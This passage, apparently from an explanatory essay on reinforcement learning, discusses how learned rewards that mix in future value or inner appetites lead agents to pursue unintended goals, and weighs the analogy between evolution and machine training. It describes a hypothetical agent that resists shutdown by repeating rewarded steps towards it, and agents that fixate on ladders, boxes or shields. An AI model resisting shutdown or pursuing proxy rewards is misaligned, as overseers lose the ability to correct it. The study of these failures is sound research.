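where r is the true reward, V is the value of being in a situation, and b is the degree of mixing, from 0 to 1. If we count V from the waiting situation, the means have a value of 97.02, because reaching them saves 98 steps of waiting that are each worth 0.99 on average. The end has a value of 99.01. With b = 0.021, staying at the means appears to earn 1.06 per step and the full cycle only 1.01. A mixture containing about 2% value is enough to ruin the agent's behaviour.

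The mixing can be much worse than this. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps based on reward and future value, the usual method learns the value function V instead of the reward r. They also describe an agent, trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

Their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-situation example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to the most rewarding situation but can easily stay in a valuable one with below-average reward. The thirsty agent could have had this problem too, since it could drink as often as it liked. The outer search avoided it by scoring each reward on the meals an agent ate over its whole lifetime, which ruled out penalties that kept agents beside the water. When people compare short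 clips instead, there is no such lifetime check.

Mixing means with ends could even make an agent avoid being switched off. Marklund and colleagues imagine a case where people want an agent to shut down, and the learned reward function also gives reward for steps towards shutdown. The agent may then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. It would appear to want to survive, although nobody had rewarded survival.

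### Appetites that outlast their use

Learning corrects the value of the red leaves when they stop leading to food, but it does not correct the inner reward itself. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward was −0.05 for each step of hunger, but −0.01 if one of the boxes was half-open. Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes that contained no food, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

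If the food had never come, the reward would still have favoured opening boxes. Erasing everything the agent had learned would not have ended the habit for long, because the agent would have relearned it from the same reward. An agent rewarded only for meals would have had no lasting reason to open empty boxes.

Human appetites can persist in the same way after they stop being useful. A taste for sugar helped people get enough energy when food was scarce, and it remains strong where sugar is cheap and plentiful. A learned reward usually loses its power unless it continues to be paired with food or other basic rewards, but Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which the chance to explore kept motivating animals without further pairing.

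An appetite of this kind does not meet the strict definition of a persistent preference, because the reward that formed it is still present. Only the benefit that led the outer process to select that reward is gone. To test for persistence, an experimenter would also have to switch off the inner reward while the agent kept learning. The result would depend on the learning method, as it did for the forager.

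Fixed inner rewards can therefore produce very stable preferences, but these may not help the agent survive. Bailey's creatures with fixed rewards kept collecting coins until they died out. Changing the rewards saved most populations from the coins, but it is also risky. If the nutritious coins disappeared, creatures that had come to depend on them would start with little reward for eating anything else.

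### Evolution and machine training

People often cite the gap between what evolution selected for and what humans want as evidence that trained machines will also acquire goals their designers did not intend. Critics object that evolution is a poor model of machine training. Evolution changes genes, which cannot contain most of what an adult knows, so it has to influence much of human behaviour indirectly, through inner rewards. It cannot correct a person who satisfies those rewards without having children. Policy-gradient training directly adjusts the weights that produce behaviour, many times within what would be one lifetime. The simple forager has no inner reward that could drift away from the outer one.

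Natural selection may also be a weaker kind of optimisation. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that organisms adapt well enough to survive and reproduce but do not generally maximise anything. If so, human appetites may not be a reliable guide to what happens when an agent is trained hard to maximise reward.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that some machine training has two levels. When developers learn a reward from human choices, what people want corresponds to fitness, and the learned reward corresponds to an appetite. A second level can also develop without anyone designing it. During training, Yoshida's agent with a memory learned to track moving food, and it then did so with its weights fixed. Training was the outer process, and the agent's adaptation within each life was the inner one. Nobody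 has shown, however, that its network contains an inner reward.

Survival behaviour and misplaced goals can both arise even with only one level. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulated agents that change only by mutation and receive no reward. Those with a built-in compass evolved to make long journeys between the sea and the land to gather food and water. Direct training produced misplaced goals in the agents that kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone.

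Agents trained with policy gradients are better evidence about that kind of training than human appetites are. The comparison with evolution is most useful for agents whose reward comes from another learning process. For a simple forager trained directly on its reward, the comparison shows that selecting for one result can give a learner lasting preferences for something else, but we can't use it to estimate how often direct training will do the same.
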